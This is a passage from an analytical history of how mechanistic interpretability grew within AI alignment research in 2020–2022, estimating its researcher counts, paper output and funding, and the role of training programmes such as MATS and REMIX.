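The effect of MATS on individual careers can vary. Marius Hobbhahn, from the winter 2022–23 cohort, founded Apollo Research, which would not exist without MATS, according to one reply to the alumni survey. Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort, founded Timaeus to study how a network's internal structure develops during training. According to the reply about Timaeus, similar research would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later. Wes Gurnee studied with Nanda in that cohort and later joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. In between, he finished a PhD on interpretability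 at MIT, so the programme was only part of his training.

There were also few jobs in mechanistic interpretability. In April 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated in *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the whole subfield had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them at Anthropic. REMIX alone had planned to take up to 50 people in one winter. Most of its participants could not have become full-time researchers in the subfield.

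### Programmes that followed the field

These programmes did not start the shift toward interpretability, which was already under way when the first MLAB began in January 2022. By then, Anthropic had published *A Mathematical Framework*, Redwood had taken up interpretability, and Open Philanthropy's call for proposals was about to close. MATS was training theorists at the time. REMIX was announced a year after the call for proposals and six months after the resulting grants.

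Interpretability research influenced the training programmes more than they influenced it. Redwood's research became the syllabus of REMIX, and a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team became a MATS mentor and wrote the guides that beginners used.

The programmes widened the shift. In 2020 a newcomer who wanted to research interpretability more or less had to persuade Olah's team to take them on, or find a sympathetic professor. By early 2023 the same person could follow a free guide, pick a problem from a list and apply for a mentor. That probably changed what many newcomers worked on, including some who would have joined the field anyway. Someone who had already decided to work on alignment would add nothing to an estimate like BlueDot's, but might have become a theorist without REMIX. The surveys covered whether people would have entered the field, but not which topic they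 would have chosen, so the size of this effect is unknown.

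## How many people and how much money moved

Nobody tracked alignment researchers as they changed topics between 2020 and 2022, so any estimate of the shift's size has to rely on lists of organisations, papers and grants that people compiled for other purposes, often years later.

### The size of the field

Estimates for 2020 and 2021 put the number of technical alignment researchers at roughly 50 to 100. In September 2022, McAleese guessed how many full-time researchers worked at each of 21 organisations and research groups. He added 80 people outside these groups, including independent researchers, students and participants in programmes such as MATS. The total came to 277, which he rounded to 300.

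He got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up the lowest plausible figure for every group, and then the highest. The true number could be near either end only if almost all his guesses were wrong in the same direction.

Part of the apparent growth since 2020 comes from differences in counting. Other people's estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 300. An early version of McAleese's count treated authors on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, as a separate group. After a reader pointed out that most worked for organisations already on the list, McAleese looked up each author. In the finished post, McAleese still calls 100 a conservative order-of-magnitude figure, and one of the post's growth models gives about 200. The field grew sixfold in two years or hardly at all, depending on which estimates are compared, but three- to fivefold growth seems most likely.

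### One dataset, two answers

None of those estimates separates interpretability from other work. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) does, in a list of about 70 technical organisations with a total of 629 full-time-equivalent staff. It lists each organisation's founding year, size (usually as of 2025) and a single research category. Three of the groups in the interpretability category existed in 2022: Anthropic (40 people in 2025), David Bau's group (12) and Max Tegmark's group (5).

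To graph the field's history, McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its listed size since the year it was founded. That gives 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 interpretability researchers in 2022. In the comments he conceded that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. Anthropic would then have added 39 people in the four years after 2021, or 9.75 a year, reaching 10.75 in 2022. Bau's and Tegmark's groups, both listed as founded in 2022, would have had one person each, bringing the total for that year to about 13.

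The same two assumptions can be applied to every organisation on the list that existed in 2022.

| People in 2022 | Same size since founding | Steady growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 10.75 |
| Bau's group | 12 | 1 |
| Tegmark's group | 5 | 1 |
| All interpretability | 57 | 12.75 |
| All technical organisations | 386 | about 160 |
| Interpretability's share | 15% | 8% |

The figure of 57 is almost certainly too high. In 2024, Olah and colleagues estimated that there were about 50 full-time positions worldwide, including only 17 at Anthropic, whereas steady growth would have given the company about 30 by then. One likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic's 40 people include some who worked on other kinds of safety research, since each organisation has only one category.

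But 13 could easily be too low, because McAleese chose most categories by what organisations were doing in 2025. He lists Redwood under AI control, which it took up after leaving interpretability, so the count omits its 2022 interpretability researchers. He lists OpenAI under language model safety, so the count also omits Olah's team there. As a result, the list has no interpretability researchers in 2020, and the team's move to Anthropic in 2021 looks like the start of a new field. He lists Google DeepMind's 30 people under miscellaneous research, although he mentioned its mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the people he meant to include.

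The sizes are uncertain too. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another, on a cross-post of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* to a different forum, thought the list left out dozens of organisations that did at least some safety work. A third noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since his 2022 post. His estimate of the field's size in 2016 had risen from under 50 people to over 100, partly because he had added organisations and partly because of the constant-size assumption.

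### What people counted in 2022

Estimates from the time don't depend on projecting later sizes backward. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) summarised 24 organisations, academic groups and smaller projects, and listed interpretability as a main approach for three: Anthropic, Redwood and Conjecture.

| Organisation | Thomas and Eli | McAleese, with range | Other work in 2022 |
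|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 35 technical staff | 15 (5–40) | Human feedback, scaling laws |
| Redwood | 12–15 research staff | 12 (10–20) | Adversarial training |
| Conjecture | About 20 staff | 10 (5–20) | Automating alignment research, theory |
| Total | 67–70 | 37 | |

The totals differ mainly because Thomas and Eli gave staff numbers for Anthropic and Conjecture, while McAleese tried to count only safety researchers. He had low confidence in his figure for Anthropic. Both totals overstate how many people at the three organisations studied interpretability, because all three also did other research.

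Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021, raised about $10 million from investors in 2022 and grew from four people to more than 20. Its interpretability team did early work on the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic later used. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* described a "surge in interest" over the previous two to three years and named five organisations in the field: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. That same month, Conjecture began turning to building AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, and many of its interpretability researchers later left. Redwood was also losing interest that winter, so two of the five organisations were moving away from interpretability.

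Interpretability researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind are harder to count. Thomas and Eli estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and DeepMind had 20 to 25, but they didn't mention interpretability in their short summaries of the two companies' approaches. Both companies probably had small interpretability teams.

EleutherAI, an online research collective that began in 2020, contributed mostly by training and releasing language models. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Researchers outside AI companies could download its weights, which they couldn't do with GPT-3.

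### Papers and posts

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences, together accepted 26 AI safety papers in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 48 in 2022. These counts come from a language model that classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. Safety papers were 0.7% of all accepted papers in 2020 and 1.0% in 2022. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

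This evidence suggests the shift had hardly begun by 2022, but conference papers are a poor guide to what alignment researchers were doing. Olah's team published *Zoom In* in *Distill* and its transformer research on its own website. Other work appeared only as forum posts. Redwood's 2022 conference paper was about its earlier adversarial training project, and its indirect object study reached a conference in 2023. Conference papers therefore appeared about a year after the research and left out much of the most influential work.

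The classifier also had to separate interpretability papers about safety from other interpretability papers. It had another category for papers on explaining AI systems and making them more reliable, and some academic interpretability research presumably ended up there. The boundary between that category and safety is unclear, and moving it slightly could change a yearly total of 48 by a large percentage.

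For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) searched the places where alignment researchers usually wrote and collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints (papers put online before peer review). The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that increase must be due to the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which gave researchers a reason to publish notes they might otherwise have kept private.

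Kirchner and colleagues used software to map articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then divided the map into five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Interpretability has no cluster of its own, perhaps because it was too small. But the researchers chose the number of clusters, and with more clusters interpretability might have separated from tool alignment, which covers systems such as language models.

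The analysis also underrepresented interpretability because it covered only the forum and preprints, leaving out 49 articles collected from *Distill*. Counting articles favours theorists who post often. Stuart Armstrong alone had 154 articles in the foundations cluster, the largest of the five. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had 25 authors and would have counted as one article if the analysis had included it.

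In Kirchner and colleagues' data, the number of alignment preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. The researchers suspected a gap in the data, because they had extended an older collection from 2020 by hand. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers, ran it over one of the preprint server's main AI sections, and found that alignment preprints had in fact been growing as fast as forum posts.

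Keyword searches give a more direct measure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counted 34 preprints in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 81 in 2022 that matched terms related to mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. The number doubled in the first year and then rose by 17%. A separate search for AI safety preprints of all kinds found 351 in 2021 and 427 in 2022, a rise of 22%. By this measure, interpretability did not grow faster than the rest of the field between 2021 and 2022. The same was true from 2022 to 2025, when interpretability preprints multiplied about eightfold and safety preprints about ninefold.

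The doubling from 2020 to 2021 may be partly due to a change in terminology. "Mechanistic interpretability" was a new term in 2020, so a search for it misses earlier papers that did similar work under another name.

### The people already doing it

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread. Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. Saliency maps were then the usual way to explain vision models, though researchers were losing confidence in them, and reverse engineering a model through its weights was a departure from that approach.

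Interpretability work was less of a departure for language models, which Olah's team began studying in 2021. Academics in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016. They trained probes to find grammatical information in activations, studied what attention heads attended to, and linked individual neurons to sentiment or syntax. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at NLP conferences. In 2020 the field's main association added an interpretability track to its conference. At that time the alignment field had one small interpretability team, which studied image models.

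The alignment and academic communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, alignment researchers shared most of their interpretability work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many academics didn't know it existed. When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, some academics complained that they were reinventing old methods and ignoring years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this often happened, though they also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular. They describe the work on induction heads as a genuine advance because it explained how two attention heads worked together, while earlier studies had mostly looked at heads one at a time.

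A count of mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four in use:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, for example by changing an activation and seeing how the output changes;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- research by people from the community that grew up around Olah's work and the alignment forums;
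- all research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

Bau's study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts meets both technical definitions because it was a causal experiment on the model's internals. But Neel Nanda classified the study as not mechanistic in his 2022 guide to the field. He credited the study with the technique of restoring activations, which he did classify as mechanistic. McAleese counts Bau's whole group under interpretability.

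Many NLP researchers later began calling their work mechanistic, without changing what they did, once students, funders and conference organisers took an interest in the term. Someone who trained probes in 2019 and was still training them in 2024 could be counted in a keyword search as a new mechanistic interpretability researcher.

Academic interpretability research was also far larger than the alignment field's. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped scientific papers by the papers they cited. They found two clusters with a lot of interpretability research, one with 3,521 papers (about 86% relevant) and one with 1,483 (about 79% relevant), for a total of roughly 4,200 relevant papers. They left out a cluster on language models because it mixed interpretability with general work on building and testing such models, so the total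 probably misses much of the NLP community's interpretability work.

Interpretability research in these two clusters had been growing quickly since the second half of the 2010s, before the shift in alignment began. The United States published the most, closely followed by the European Union. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europeans may have been responding to the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some read as giving citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions. That motive would be unrelated to deceptive alignment or to any worst-case standard.

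If the count includes all these academics, the few dozen alignment researchers who took up interpretability hardly change it. The shift was large only relative to the alignment field, which was small.

### A rough count of people

A rough estimate is that 20 to 50 people in the alignment field worked mainly on interpretability at the end of 2022. Anthropic probably had 5 to 15 of them. Redwood and Conjecture had 7 to 15, if between a third and two thirds of the 22 researchers McAleese counted there worked mainly on interpretability. OpenAI, DeepMind, academics with alignment funding and independent researchers might add 5 to 20. The upper end of the total is probably too high, given Olah and colleagues' estimate for 2024.

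In 2020 nearly everyone doing this work was among the nine contributors to the Circuits thread. Some of those nine only helped, so five to nine people is a reasonable range.

| | 2020 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly working on interpretability | 5–9 | 20–50 |
| Technical alignment researchers | About 50 | About 280 |
| Interpretability's share | 10–18% | 7–18% |

The number of interpretability researchers therefore grew two- to tenfold. Their share of the field might have almost doubled, stayed the same or fallen by more than half. This result is surprisingly weak given how obvious the shift seemed to people at the time, but most other branches of the field were growing too.

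Only a few people clearly left another alignment topic for interpretability, and the best-documented cases are at Redwood. Many of the others who took up interpretability were new to alignment and often came from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for them.

Interpretability's reputation probably grew faster than its headcount. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field", but also compares it to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before switching it on. A subject can dominate conversations, reading lists and newcomers' plans even when fewer than one in five researchers work on it.

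Much of the growth also came after 2022. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said mechanistic interpretability had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. He was counting everyone involved, not only people working on it full-time.

### The money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only $1.04 million in grants specifically for interpretability, in a table covering 2005 to mid-2026. From this, it calculates that there was about 37 times as much interpretability research as would be expected from its funding.

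The figure of $1.04 million is too low. Open Philanthropy's 2022 and 2024 interpretability grants to Bau's group total about $1.66 million, so the table must omit or relabel at least one of them. The table also classifies Redwood under AI control, as McAleese's list does, even for grants from 2021 and 2022. It includes $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund that Redwood never received.

Funders were giving more to nearly everything. According to the *Genealogy*, Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. That is more than four times the roughly $19 million it spent on all its AI work in 2020, though the two figures come from different counts and may not cover the same grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving to all causes rose from $5.45 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021. Funding for interpretability could therefore have grown severalfold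 without any funder favoring it over other work.

The table below gives the main known sums from 2021 to early 2023. "Mixed" means some of the money went to interpretability, or probably did, but no public record shows how much. Some rows overlap.

| Money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to Bau's group, November 2022 | $562,128 | Interpretability |
| Open Philanthropy's awards from its 2021 call | $16.6 million | Mixed; about a quarter of recipients in interpretability |
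| Open Philanthropy to Redwood, 2021 and 2022 | $20 million | Mixed; includes office space for other groups |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Redwood | $1.27 million | Mixed |
| Investors in Conjecture, 2022 | About $10 million | Mixed; includes commercial products |
| Investors in Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million | Mixed; mostly for building and studying large models |
| Investors in Anthropic, 2022 | $580 million | Mixed; mostly for computing infrastructure |
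| Open Philanthropy to MATS, first three cohorts | $5.2 million | General |
| FTX Future Fund to AI safety, 2022 | $18.7 million, probably not all paid | General |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all grants, 2021 and 2022 | $37.5 million | General; includes other causes |

Bau's grant, the smallest sum in the table, is the only one that was certainly for interpretability. Estimating the philanthropic total requires two assumptions. If a quarter of the money from Open Philanthropy's call went to interpretability, that is about $4.2 million. If half of the $14 million Redwood had for its own work went to interpretability, that adds $7 million. With Bau's grant, the total is about $12 million over roughly two years. This is a lot for a subject with a few dozen researchers, but only about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy reportedly gave to technical safety in 2021 alone.

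Anthropic could have outspent all of these donors on interpretability with just 2% of the money it raised.
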